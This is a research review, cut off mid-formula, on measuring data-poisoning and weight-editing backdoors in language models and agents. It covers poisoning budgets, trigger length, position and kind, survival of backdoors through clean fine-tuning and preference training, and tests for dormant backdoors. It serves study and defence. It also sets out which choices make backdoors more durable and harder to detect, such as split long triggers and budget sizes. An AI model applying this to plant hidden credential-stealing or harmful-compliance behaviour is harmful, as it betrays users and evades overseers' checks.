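*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter tool-using agent. The backdoor made the agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year, and the team counted it as planted if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data,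 again predicted success.

The share of poisoned examples did affect false triggering. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 planted backdoors fired on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. A test with equal counts of poisoned examples but very different shares could therefore compare a hidden backdoor with one that is noticeable because it fires without the trigger, and ASR alone would not show the difference.

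The number of poisoned examples required is also constant only within one setting. It was between 100 and 250 documents for gibberish, 50 to 90 examples for German in GPT-3.5-turbo and at least 750 for the agent. Comparing two methods at 250 examples each is fair only if they have the same target behaviour, model and training procedure.

### Why the same examples can have different effects

Dense batches made poison less efficient in Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments. When a larger part of each poisoned batch was poison, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. The proposed explanation is that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If a batch holds $M$ examples and a share $d$ of them is poisoned, then $k$ poisoned examples fill

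$$s = \frac{k}{dM}$$

batches. Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples. At a density of 10%, 1,024 poisoned examples last for ten updates, but at 50% they are used up in two. The researchers leave this explanation for future work to test, and they expect such dense poisoning to be rare in real attacks. It is common in laboratory comparisons, though, where the attacker often runs the training.

The learning rate affects how much each update changes the model. Lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% in GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90. The position of the poison can matter for the same reason. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning was very effective with a constant learning rate, but poison at the end had little effect when the rate declined over the run, because the updates were small by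 then. Two attacks with identical poisoned data can have different effective budgets, so a comparison should hold constant the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data as well as the number of examples.

### What extra poison may buy after the ASR reaches 100%

All of these results concern planting a backdoor and do not show how much poison it needs to survive fine-tuning. The ASR at release may not show this either, because it can approach 100% at low poisoning rates. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the ASR on film reviews was already close to 100% when 1% or 2% of the training data was poisoned. The study tested rates up to 10%, but the ASR could barely rise beyond 2%.

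More poisoned examples can still widen the margin between the target behaviour and the next-best output. A wider margin may help the backdoor survive clean fine-tuning. This seems to have happened in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, where stronger versions of one backdoor kept a higher ASR.

A method tested with 2,000 poisoned examples might look more durable than one tested with 200, even if the methods are equally good and both start at 100%. Measuring the backdoor loss at release would help detect this.

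### Experiments that vary the budget and then train on clean data

Experiments can test whether more poison makes a backdoor more durable by planting the same backdoor with several poisoning budgets and then applying the same clean training to each model. Such experiments are much rarer than tests at release, and the existing ones do not settle the question.

After Souly and colleagues trained the backdoored Llama model on 100,000 clean examples, its ASR was near zero for every poisoning budget. In their main result, the same amount of clean data had hardly any effect when it was mixed with the poison. A model can relearn the backdoor from poisoned examples that remain in its training data, but clean training after release contains none. Their finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data is therefore little evidence of how much clean training a backdoor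 can withstand after release. The near-zero ASRs also don't prove that a larger budget is useless, because backdoors from larger budgets could have lasted longer before they all disappeared.

Their tests on GPT-3.5-turbo are no more decisive, because they compared only two budgets and the later training directly contradicted the target behaviour. The Pythia backdoors whose decay curves crossed had poisoned batches of different density and frequency, but the researchers poisoned each model until its ASR was near 100%, so they did not hold the total amount of poison fixed.

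Hu and colleagues covered a much wider range of poisoning rates. They planted the rare-string backdoor in their 4-billion-parameter agent at lower rates, training once per rate, and measured the ASR over 32 attempts after clean SFT, DPO and RL.

| Share of pretraining tokens | Approximate number of poisoned documents | ASR after all clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
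| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

A larger budget seems to help, since 500,000 documents left far more of the backdoor than 50,000 did. But the 20.0% for the larger budget comes from the most successful of three runs. The average was 10.5% and the lowest 3.8%, so the true drop between the two budgets may be considerably smaller than the table suggests. Of the two lower poisoning rates, the smaller left more of the backdoor, which Hu and colleagues put down to noise between runs. The choice of prompts could also explain it, since the difference is only about 8 successes against 14 in roughly 1,000 test prompts. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even these few successes seem to come from the backdoor.

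The experiment measures how dangerous the final agent is for a given poisoning budget better than it measures how durable the backdoor is. An agent with a low final ASR may have lost its backdoor during clean training or may never have learned a strong one, and the ASR before SFT doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

### Fifteen prompts against a poisoned training run

The comparison is hardest when one method poisons data and the other edits weights. BadEdit, an editing method from Li and colleagues, needs only 15 example texts. Li and colleagues also limited the methods that train on poisoned data to 15 examples, then fine-tuned every model on the full clean set of film reviews. The results below are for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column comes from a separate comparison, in which the training methods could use all 67,349 examples and poisoned them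 at a rate of 50%.

| Method | ASR at release, 15 examples | ASR after clean fine-tuning, 15 examples | ASR at release, 67,349 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 100% | 100% | – |
| Ordinary poisoning (BadNet) | 73.7% | 22.2% | 99.3% |
| Poisoning of selected layers | 91.2% | 4.8% | 99.8% |
| Poisoning with outputs tied to a clean model | 54.7% | 29.3% | 99.8% |

BadEdit clearly outperforms the training methods when each gets 15 examples. But 15 examples suit editing and are far too few for training, and Li and colleagues suspect that the trained models overfitted. With the full data, the training methods match BadEdit at release, but that comparison does not include results after clean fine-tuning. It therefore leaves open the fairer question of whether a *well-trained* poisoned backdoor would also have survived.

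Matching the poisoning rate would not make the budgets comparable. BadEdit uses its 15 texts both with and without the trigger, so half of its data could be counted as poisoned. That is the same rate as in the large training runs, which use thousands of times as much data.

Counting only the 15 examples also leaves out much of what makes BadEdit's edit work. The method estimates statistics of the model's existing knowledge from a sample of other inputs, calculates a desired internal state for each example and then changes about 31 million weights. Each example helps to specify the weight change directly, whereas a poisoned example in a training set only influences the weights through training.

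Even with BadEdit alone, backdoors made from 15 prompts vary in strength. The ASR at release was 100% in GPT2-XL but 53% in Cui and colleagues' Qwen model, which was the same size but had a different target reply. In the Qwen model, the edited backdoor outlasted one made by ordinary poisoning with 2,000 reviews, which started at a similar ASR. This comparison is stronger evidence of the edit's durability than the test with 15 examples each, though it covers only one model.

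It makes more sense to compare methods by what a given attacker could do. An attacker who can only slip text into a training set cannot use BadEdit, which requires access to the weights. One who has the weights can choose between editing and training, and is unlikely to be limited to 15 examples. Li and colleagues note that a chatbot could write the 15, and it could presumably write 1,500 as well. For that attacker, time and damage to the model are more realistic limits. BadEdit took two minutes on GPT2-XL, while ordinary poisoning with the full data took more than two hours and did more harm to performance on unrelated tasks. Researchers could give each method the same computing time and the same permitted loss of clean accuracy, let each use as much data as it can within those limits, and then compare how well the backdoors survive fine-tuning.

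### Equal budget, equal starting ASR or the whole curve

Researchers can reasonably compare methods in three ways, which can give different winners. In the following invented example, they plant backdoors with methods A and B at five budgets and give every model the same clean fine-tuning. Each cell gives the ASR at release and after fine-tuning.

| Poisoned examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
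| 100 | 60% → 18% | 20% → 8% |
| 200 | 90% → 36% | 60% → 30% |
| 400 | 100% → 45% | 90% → 63% |
| 800 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 80% |
| 1,600 | 100% → 52% | 100% → 95% |

Comparing methods at an equal budget suits a defender who can estimate how much poison an attacker could get into the data. With 200 poisoned examples each, method A leaves the more dangerous model after fine-tuning, with an ASR of 36% against 30% for method B. This comparison can't show why A comes out ahead. In this case, A had a higher ASR before fine-tuning and stays ahead even though it keeps only 40% of it, while B keeps half of its own.

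Methods with equal poisoning budgets can also differ in other ways that affect the comparison. Hu and colleagues used the same number of tokens for their two kinds of poisoned document, but the prose documents came in 50 styles and the imitation conversations in only 20. This variety may partly explain why the prose documents were more successful. Cui and colleagues' poisoning attacks were otherwise matched, but P-Trojan and BadNet-CE first use the model's gradients to search for a trigger, which requires computing time and access to the model that ordinary poisoning does not need.

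Methods can be compared at **equal starting ASR**. To start at 90%, A needs 200 examples and B needs 400. After fine-tuning, A is at 36% and B at 63%, so the ranking reverses. This design better shows which method makes a backdoor of a given measured strength last longer, but it ignores that B used twice as much poison. The shared starting ASR should be well below 100%, because different budgets can all reach 100%. If B starts at 100%, it could end at 80% or 95%, depending on the budget the researchers chose.

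Starting ASRs below 100% can be hard to match. With one combination of poisoned and clean data, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in the random seed, and their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%, even though their training losses were almost identical. Researchers who need a starting ASR of 80% could pick a run that happened to reach it, but that backdoor might not be typical of the method. It is safer to choose the budget from one set of runs, train new models with it and keep all of them in the comparison. For backdoors that emerge only during clean SFT, researchers can match the ASR after SFT instead.

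Some comparisons match both the poisoning budget and the attack success rate (ASR) at release. In Cui and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, P-Trojan and BadNet-CE had the same budget and both started at 100% ASR, but after the cleanup round P-Trojan was still at 100% and BadNet-CE had fallen to 4%. Neither the budget nor the starting ASR can explain that gap, though a difference in initial strength still could, because two backdoors of unequal strength can both reach 100%.

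Plotting the final ASR against the poisoning budget shows that A is the greater threat up to 200 examples and B the greater from 400 on. Increasing the budget from 400 to 1,600 examples adds only 7 points to A's final ASR but 32 to B's. A comparison at a single budget would show neither result, and A's gain doesn't appear at all in the starting ASR.

Comparing two methods at five poisoning budgets, with three seeds per budget, requires training 30 poisoned models and then fine-tuning each on clean data. That is feasible for small models, as the 161 runs in *SilentCall* suggest, but not for many pretraining experiments. When a full curve would take too much compute, two budgets far apart are more informative than one, provided that each has several runs.

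Poisoning and weight editing have no common unit of budget for the horizontal axis. Researchers can instead plot ASR after fine-tuning against ASR before it, with one point for each version of each attack, and label each point with the examples, computing time and access required. If the edited backdoors lie above the poisoned ones across a range of starting ASRs, they keep more of their initial ASR, regardless of how many training examples a prompt is considered equivalent to.

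## How do the length and kind of trigger affect the comparison?

Two attacks with the same poisoning budget can use different triggers, which can affect how long the backdoors last. A longer or rarer trigger may be easier for the model to learn because it stands out from ordinary text, and fine-tuning on clean data may weaken its backdoor less. But people and filters are more likely to detect such a trigger, which the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure.

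### Words and tokens

Language models process tokens rather than words, so a trigger's length in words can be misleading. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses two one-word triggers, "BadMagic" and "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal". The second has 27 letters and no familiar parts, so most models will split it into many more tokens than the first. Two models can also split the same trigger differently, so studies should report a trigger's length in tokens for each model.

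The length of the rest of the input matters too. A 15-token trigger makes up more than half of an 11-word film review, but only a small part of a 328-word email.

### Longer triggers are easier to plant

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) describes an early experiment that varied both trigger length and poisoning rate. Dai and Chen poisoned 50 to 500 of the 10,000 film reviews used to train an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text. Their triggers were sentences of 5, 10 and 15 words, such as "I watched this 3D movie", and the longer ones contained all the words of the shorter ones. The table gives the ASR on 300 triggered reviews, averaged over five repetitions.

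| Poisoned share of the data | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, tripling the trigger's length raised the ASR by 21 points, almost as much as doubling the amount of poison did for the shortest trigger. At poisoning rates of 2% and above, length made little difference because the ASR was already close to its limit.

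Part of the effect may not come from the backdoor. The longest trigger mentions "the best cinema nearby", and the target label was "positive", so the trigger might have led even a clean classifier to label some reviews positive. Dai and Chen do not report how a clean classifier labels the triggered reviews.

Newer work on language models also finds that longer triggers are more effective. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025), the ASR rose with trigger length and came close to 100% at a length of 8. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), the ASR generally rose as random triggers grew from 20 to 80 tokens. According to both papers, longer triggers are also less stealthy. Like Dai and Chen's tests, these measure how well a backdoor works once planted and don't test whether it survives clean fine-tuning.

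### Do longer triggers survive longer?

The main evidence that the length and kind of trigger matter comes from *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023). They planted backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. The short triggers were three random words or the phrase "practice makes perfect", and the long ones were longer than the request itself. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, at three levels of intensity, using data that contained no triggers but contradicted the target behaviour. The table shows the ASR for Llama-2-13b-chat on 300 harmful requests.

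| Trigger | At release | After level 1 | After level 2 | After level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random words | 97.3% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Short phrase | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Many random words | 98.7% | 59.3% | 52.3% | 25.3% |
| Long sentence | 99.0% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 72.0% |

All four backdoors started within two points of each other, but the ones with long triggers lasted much better. But length was not the only difference. The short triggers came at the end of the request, while the long ones were split, with half before the request and half after it. The planting data for this model also contained 600 ordinary examples for the short triggers and 400 for the long ones.

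A second experiment by Cao and colleagues helps separate length from position. It used the 7-billion-parameter version of the model and five styles of trigger, from random words to poetry. These are the average ASRs after level 1.

| Trigger length | Before the request | After the request | Half before, half after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 tokens | 29.7% | 40.0% | 78.3% |
| 40–50 tokens | 33.7% | 62.3% | 93.0% |
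| 60–70 tokens | 65.3% | 76.0% | 93.7% |

Longer triggers left a higher ASR in every position, which supports the claim. But position mattered at least as much. A trigger of 20–30 tokens split between both ends left a higher ASR than one of 60–70 tokens at either end. When the trigger came after the request, three random words left an ASR of 42% in the same model, about the average for 20–30 tokens, although the planting data differed. Much of the gap in the first experiment may therefore come from position. Some of it could also reflect differences in ASR at release, since the second table contains only final ASRs.

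The effect of length also depends on the wording. In the 13-billion-parameter model, lengthening the trigger raised the ASR remaining after level 1 from 24% to 59% for random words and from under 1% to 93% for coherent text. Three random words therefore remained more effective than the short phrase, but the long sentence remained more effective than the long string of random words. An experiment with only one kind of wording would give a poor estimate of the effect of length for the other.

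Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage of long triggers to how the model represents requests. In a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the similarity between a request with and without the trigger was 0.94 for the short phrase and 0.46 for the long sentence, where 1 means the two patterns of activity point in the same direction. If the model represents the two versions almost identically, training it to refuse one will probably make it refuse the other. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only a few triggers, and their position changed along with their length. If the explanation is right, the trigger's share of the input matters more than its length, so a trigger that survives well in one-line requests might do worse in long emails.

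The model may also need only part of a long trigger. With a random half of the words removed from the long sentence, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model still worked on 63.3% of requests, compared with 96.3% for the full sentence. With three quarters removed, it worked on 8.3%. Near-trigger accuracy would therefore be low if the near-triggers were incomplete copies of the sentence.

In their earlier *Neurotoxin* experiments on federated learning, Zhang and colleagues found that trigger length can also change the gap between two methods. The table shows how many rounds of clean training each backdoor lasted before its ASR fell below 50%.

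| Trigger length | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin | Neurotoxin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds | 3.8 times |
| 2 words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds | 1.7 times |
| 3 words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds | 1.6 times |

The ordinary attack lasted longer with each word added to the trigger, but Neurotoxin showed no such trend. The measured advantage would therefore be more than twice as large with one-word triggers as with three-word triggers. These results don't isolate the effect of length either, because the trigger was the beginning of a sentence and the target was the rest of it, so shortening the trigger made the target longer and therefore harder to produce. For chat models, the evidence that longer triggers survive better still comes mainly from Cao and colleagues' own experiments.

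### Trigger length in the P-Trojan experiments

Cui and colleagues used triggers of 3 tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 10 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 15 in LLaMA3.2-1B. Within each model, the three poisoning attacks (P-Trojan, BadNet and BadNet-CE) had triggers of the same length, so length cannot explain why P-Trojan outlasted the other two. The weight-editing attack, BadEdit, kept its original setup, so its trigger may have had a different length.

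Comparisons between the models are less fair, because trigger length changed along with the model. After the cleanup round, BadNet-CE had an ASR of 91% in the smallest model, 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 77% in LLaMA3.2-1B. Cui and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline with model size. But the last two models are fairly close in size, and the trigger in LLaMA3.2-1B, where the backdoor survived, was 50% longer. The difference between them could come from the trigger, the model family or the size.

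At release, BadNet had a lower ASR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one. Trigger length is a less likely explanation for this gap, because the larger model had the longer trigger. If longer triggers are easier to plant, equal lengths would have widened the gap.

P-Trojan and BadNet-CE search for an effective trigger, and a longer trigger also gives them more candidates to choose from. With a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, there are about $10^{14}$ possible three-token triggers and about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token triggers. P-Trojan's near-perfect survival in the larger models therefore doesn't show that it would survive as well there with only three tokens. Testing each attack with all three trigger lengths in all three models would separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

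### Different kinds of trigger

According to Kurita and colleagues, rare strings survive fine-tuning better as triggers because they hardly appear in clean data. The *Neurotoxin* experiments fit this explanation. The backdoor from the ordinary attack disappeared almost immediately when its trigger used words common in the training data, but lasted longer with rarer phrases such as "Roads in Athens".

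**Ordinary phrases** can occur in the user's data by chance. If a phrase appears in one of every 2,000 ordinary prompts, a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples has a 92% chance of containing it at least once. The normal answer paired with it then works against the backdoor. Other phrases may also set off the backdoor. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), the trigger was the word "Briefly", but many of its synonyms worked too. Counting only the word itself would underestimate how often ordinary prompts set off the backdoor.

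A backdoor can activate by accident even if its trigger is rare. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each of several triggers. Models trained with long, instruction-style phrases, such as "You are a SQL expert", showed the target behaviour on 94% to 95% of inputs with the trigger and 0% to 18% of inputs without it. Models trained with short medical phrases had many more false activations, even though those phrases were rare in ordinary text. The study concludes that length appears to matter more than rarity. But the long phrases also had a recognisable format and a predictable position, either of which could have helped the models learn exactly when to respond. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, also report fewer false activations when a trigger requires more keywords.

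**Topics and meanings** used as triggers have no fixed wording, so their length in tokens is not a useful measure. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* hypothesises that these triggers affect more of the model and are therefore harder to remove than particular words, but notes that few researchers have compared the two kinds under the same conditions. A fair comparison may need a different poisoning budget for each kind, because the poisoned examples for a topic have to cover enough of it for the model to recognise it.

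Code structure can also serve as a trigger, such as a renamed variable or an added line that never runs. Some of these changes aren't possible in every program, since a function with no variables has nothing to rename. Researchers should therefore compare structural triggers on programs that allow all of them. They should also test other unusual changes, because the model may have learned to react to odd-looking code in general.

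Some triggers don't fit any of these groups. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the whole input, so there are no trigger tokens to count or match. Researchers could still match it with another trigger that occurs about as often in ordinary use.

### An ordinary path against a rare string

The largest reported gap between two kinds of trigger comes from Hu and colleagues, who poisoned the pretraining of command-line agents. After all the clean training, the ASR over 32 attempts in their 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.7% for ordinary file paths containing a company's name and 10.5% for a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the ASR across the three training runs ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% for the paths and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the string.

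The two triggers, however, appeared in different tasks. The paths appeared in requests to set something up, such as preparing a group of servers with a remote setup script. The malicious command downloads and runs a script, so it resembles a reasonable answer to those requests. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking whether certain files had changed in the past 48 hours, where the malicious command had to replace a quite different answer.

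The setup requests did not elicit the command from agents without a backdoor, but they may have made it easier for an existing backdoor to work. Hu and colleagues also put the rare string at a random position in the same unrelated tasks, which gave an ASR of 12.5%. The short block of text that normally surrounded the string was therefore not the main reason for its low ASR, but the type of task could be.

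The triggers also differed in that the string was always the same, while the paths shared only a general pattern. Seeing many different paths may have helped the agents apply the backdoor to new situations.

Researchers could also test the existing agents, without retraining them, by putting the paths into the unrelated tasks and the rare string into the setup requests. If the ASR varied with the task rather than the trigger, most of the gap would come from the task.

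The gap in ASR between the two backdoors was almost as large after SFT as at the end of the pipeline. Over the later stages, the path backdoor kept all of its ASR and the string backdoor kept about 80%, so the final gap does not measure the difference in persistence over the whole pipeline.

### What to hold fixed and what to report

Researchers comparing attack methods should use the same triggers for each method where possible. If a method only works with a trigger it generates, the other methods' triggers should at least have the same number of tokens and the same position. The spacing between a trigger's words also matters. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) inserted up to 20 other tokens between the two words of the trigger "James Bond", and longer gaps lowered the ASR of a model trained on that trigger alone.

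Using triggers of the same length and kind also helps when comparing target behaviours. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* planted eight backdoors with different behaviours, such as answering in French or in capital letters, and gave each a trigger of three random words. Differences between the backdoors are therefore unlikely to come from the length or general form of the trigger.

To isolate the effect of the trigger, researchers can keep the planting method, target behaviour, clean training and test tasks the same while varying either the trigger's length or its kind. Each combination of length and kind needs several triggers, since one phrase may be unusually easy or hard to learn. Longer triggers can produce stronger backdoors from the same poisoned data, so it also helps to compare versions that have the same attack success rate (ASR) at release, at a level below 100%.

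Studies should also report how noticeable each trigger is. Two simple measures are the trigger's share of the input's tokens and how often a detector flags inputs containing it, at a stated rate of false alarms. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that examines the model's internal activity. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it flagged 99% of inputs with P-Trojan's trigger, but also 10% of clean inputs. The same test on BadNet's trigger would show whether P-Trojan's durability made it easier to detect.

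How often the trigger occurs naturally affects both the test and the danger. Researchers should count how often it appears in the fine-tuning data and in the inputs a deployed model is likely to receive. If the trigger is an ordinary path that appears in one of every 1,000 requests, and the backdoor has an ASR of 10%, an agent that handles 100,000 requests will run the malicious command about ten times without further action by the attacker. A backdoor triggered by a rare string, even with an ASR of 90%, will do nothing until someone puts the string where the agent can read it.

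## Does an attack success rate near zero mean the backdoor is gone?

After clean fine-tuning, a backdoored film-review classifier might label none of 100 negative reviews containing the trigger "cf" as positive. Its attack success rate (ASR) would be zero, but at least three different states of the model could produce that result.

The backdoor may be erased, so that "cf" affects the classifier no more than it would affect one that never had a backdoor. It may be dormant, in which case "cf" still raises the probability of "positive", perhaps from 2% to 40%, but "negative" remains the likelier label. Or it may still work under conditions that nobody tested, for instance only when "cf" is the first word. (Exact matching can also give a false zero by missing a reworded target, but a better scoring rule fixes that.)

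A test can easily miss a working backdoor. After clean SFT and RL, Zhan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter coding agent issued the malicious command on none of 100 inputs with the trigger at the first possible position, but on 7 of 100 with the trigger at a random position. More tests at the first position would not have revealed this. Testing is even harder for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. For example, *MetaBackdoor* uses a length trigger, so a defender could try thousands of suspicious words in short prompts without activating the backdoor.

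### What no successes in 100 tries rules out

Even under the right conditions, a test can come out at zero by luck. If the backdoor works on a share $p$ of triggered inputs, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Tests, all without success | Highest compatible rate |
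|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 100 tests, the limit is about 3%. (The Wilson interval for the same result reaches 4% because it is two-sided and so uses a stricter cut-off.)

A 3% rate matters if the model meets the trigger often. Over 100 different tasks with the trigger, an agent with that rate has a 95% chance of issuing the malicious command at least once. That 95% is close to the worst case consistent with the test result, not a forecast. But someone who considered every rate equally likely before the test should still put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 triggered tasks at about 50%.

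Much lower rates can also matter. A backdoor that works 0.1% of the time would go undetected in about nine out of ten tests of 100 triggered inputs, but it would produce about ten malicious commands in 10,000 triggered tasks.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker does not have to choose inputs at random. In one of Hu and colleagues' agents, all the successful attacks came from a fifth of the prompts. An attacker who finds such a prompt can use it again, so a low average rate offers little protection.

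### When clean preference training switches a backdoor off

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A fixed phrase after a harmful request made the models comply. Poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of those that taught refusal, was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

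The next stage was either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of RL in which a separate reward model scores the answers. When the data for this stage was clean, the ASR fell to near zero in every model. The preference data favoured harmless answers, so this stage trained the models directly against the target behaviour.

The team also poisoned the preference data, using the same trigger. These are the results for the smallest model after DPO.

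| Poisoned share of the refusal examples in SFT | Poisoned share of the preference pairs in DPO | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning DPO alone was very effective, so the third row adds little evidence that the earlier backdoor mattered. The shares also refer to different datasets, so 1.5% is a different number of examples in each stage.

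In the PPO experiments, poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference data had almost no effect by itself, but combining it with a backdoor from SFT produced a high ASR in the larger models. The smallest model resisted even when 10% of the preference data was poisoned. A security review that tested each stage separately would have found both attacks apparently harmless.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor rather than eliminating it. These comparisons don't establish that, because the models given poisoned preference data went there straight from poisoned SFT, without the clean training that brought the ASR to zero. The results show that clean preference training can remove or silence a backdoor that poisoned preference training keeps, but they don't show whether any of the backdoor is left in the clean-trained model.

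The team came closer to testing this with a three-stage pipeline of poisoned SFT, clean DPO, and PPO with a poisoned reward model. In both 8-billion-parameter models they tested, clean DPO largely prevented the backdoor from returning. This is at least as consistent with the backdoor having been erased as with it lying dormant, although the evidence covers only one level of reward-model poisoning. By contrast, a backdoor planted during DPO remained effective through poisoned PPO.

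Another experiment gives one hint that the SFT backdoor partly survived. The attackers used different triggers in SFT and DPO. A clean reward model then scored the final Llama model's answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The SFT trigger may therefore have kept a small effect, or the model may have responded to it only because it resembled the DPO trigger. Testing the SFT trigger on a model poisoned only in DPO would help decide between these explanations.

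### How likely is the target output?

After clean fine-tuning, the probability of the target output can help distinguish a dormant backdoor from an erased one. Zhan and colleagues use this probability to calculate a backdoor's strength at release. Researchers could measure how much the trigger raises it, then repeat the measurement in a reference model that went through the same clean training. A larger rise in the backdoored model suggests that part of the association between the trigger and the target output remains.

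Suppose a malicious command has a probability of one in a billion without the trigger and one in 10,000 with it. A hundred outputs sampled with the trigger would contain no malicious command 99% of the time, and a model that always picks the most likely token would never produce one. Measuring the command's probability directly would show that the trigger still makes it 100,000 times more likely.

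Researchers can also use likelihood to measure a rate of 0.01% without generating tens of thousands of outputs. If the model samples at temperature 1 with no further restrictions, the command's average probability over the test prompts is the rate at which the model will produce that exact command on those prompts. The true success rate may be higher, because other versions of the command would also work.

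For the same reason, an unchanged likelihood doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. The trigger might also work only in a position that the researchers didn't test. Researchers can't conclude from a raised likelihood that the backdoor will return, because Zhan and colleagues linked strength to survival through clean SFT, not to recovery from an attack success rate of zero.

### How quickly does the model relearn the backdoor?

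If a cleaned model relearns its old backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than a model that never had one, something useful for the backdoor has probably survived. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They first used published removal methods, which lowered the ASR to a few per cent or less in many cases. They then briefly trained each network on data that included a small number of poisoned images.

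After brief additional training, networks cleaned with two of the leading methods regained average ASRs of about 82% and 85%. The ASR of networks that had never had a backdoor stayed low after the same training. This is good evidence that the methods had not fully removed the backdoors, because the training alone was too brief to plant new ones.

Min and colleagues also tested "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and trains the network on triggered images with their correct labels. In one typical setting, the average ASR was 1.3% before the extra poisoned training and 2.2% after it. Exact purification resists relearning better, but it may not have erased the backdoor. The network could have learned the correct response to that trigger so well that a few poisoned images could not undo it.

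The researchers also mixed the weights of a backdoored network with those of its cleaned version in different proportions. With exact purification, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored network made up over 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, the ASR could exceed 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half. These methods had apparently stopped soon after the ASR fell, while the weights were still fairly close to those of the backdoored network. This may explain the fast relearning, but distance in the weights does not by itself show whether ordinary clean training would bring the backdoor back.

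Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison to a model that never had a backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models cleaned by two earlier pruning methods regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned examples, while models cleaned by its own method relearned more slowly. The paper also tests a model with no defence, but not one that never had a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a new backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with 50 to 90 examples, so the models that regained a high ASR from 50 may have been learning the backdoor anew. The slower relearning still favours the new method over the older ones.

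As a second control, researchers could teach the cleaned model and the reference model both the old trigger and a new one of the same kind. If the cleaned model learns both faster than the reference model, it has become easier to backdoor in general. If it learns only the old trigger faster, the old association is a more likely cause.

Whether the behaviour returns also depends on the retraining data. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes one test that retrains the model on the data that originally taught the unwanted behaviour and another that uses harmless reasoning problems. The first shows how much an attacker with access to later training could achieve. The second shows whether the behaviour returns during ordinary use of the model, which is the more relevant risk for a developer who controls all later training. Both tests measure the behaviour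 after several amounts of training, so they can distinguish a quick return from a slow one.

### Traces inside the network

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for backdoors in the internal activity of image networks. They identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in a backdoored network. They then measured how similar the activity of these neurons was in a cleaned version and in a network trained only on clean data. Write $S_{D}^{(l)}$ and $S_{C}^{(l)}$ for the similarity of the cleaned and the clean network to the backdoored one at layer $l$, on a scale where identical activity scores 1. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" over $N$ layers is

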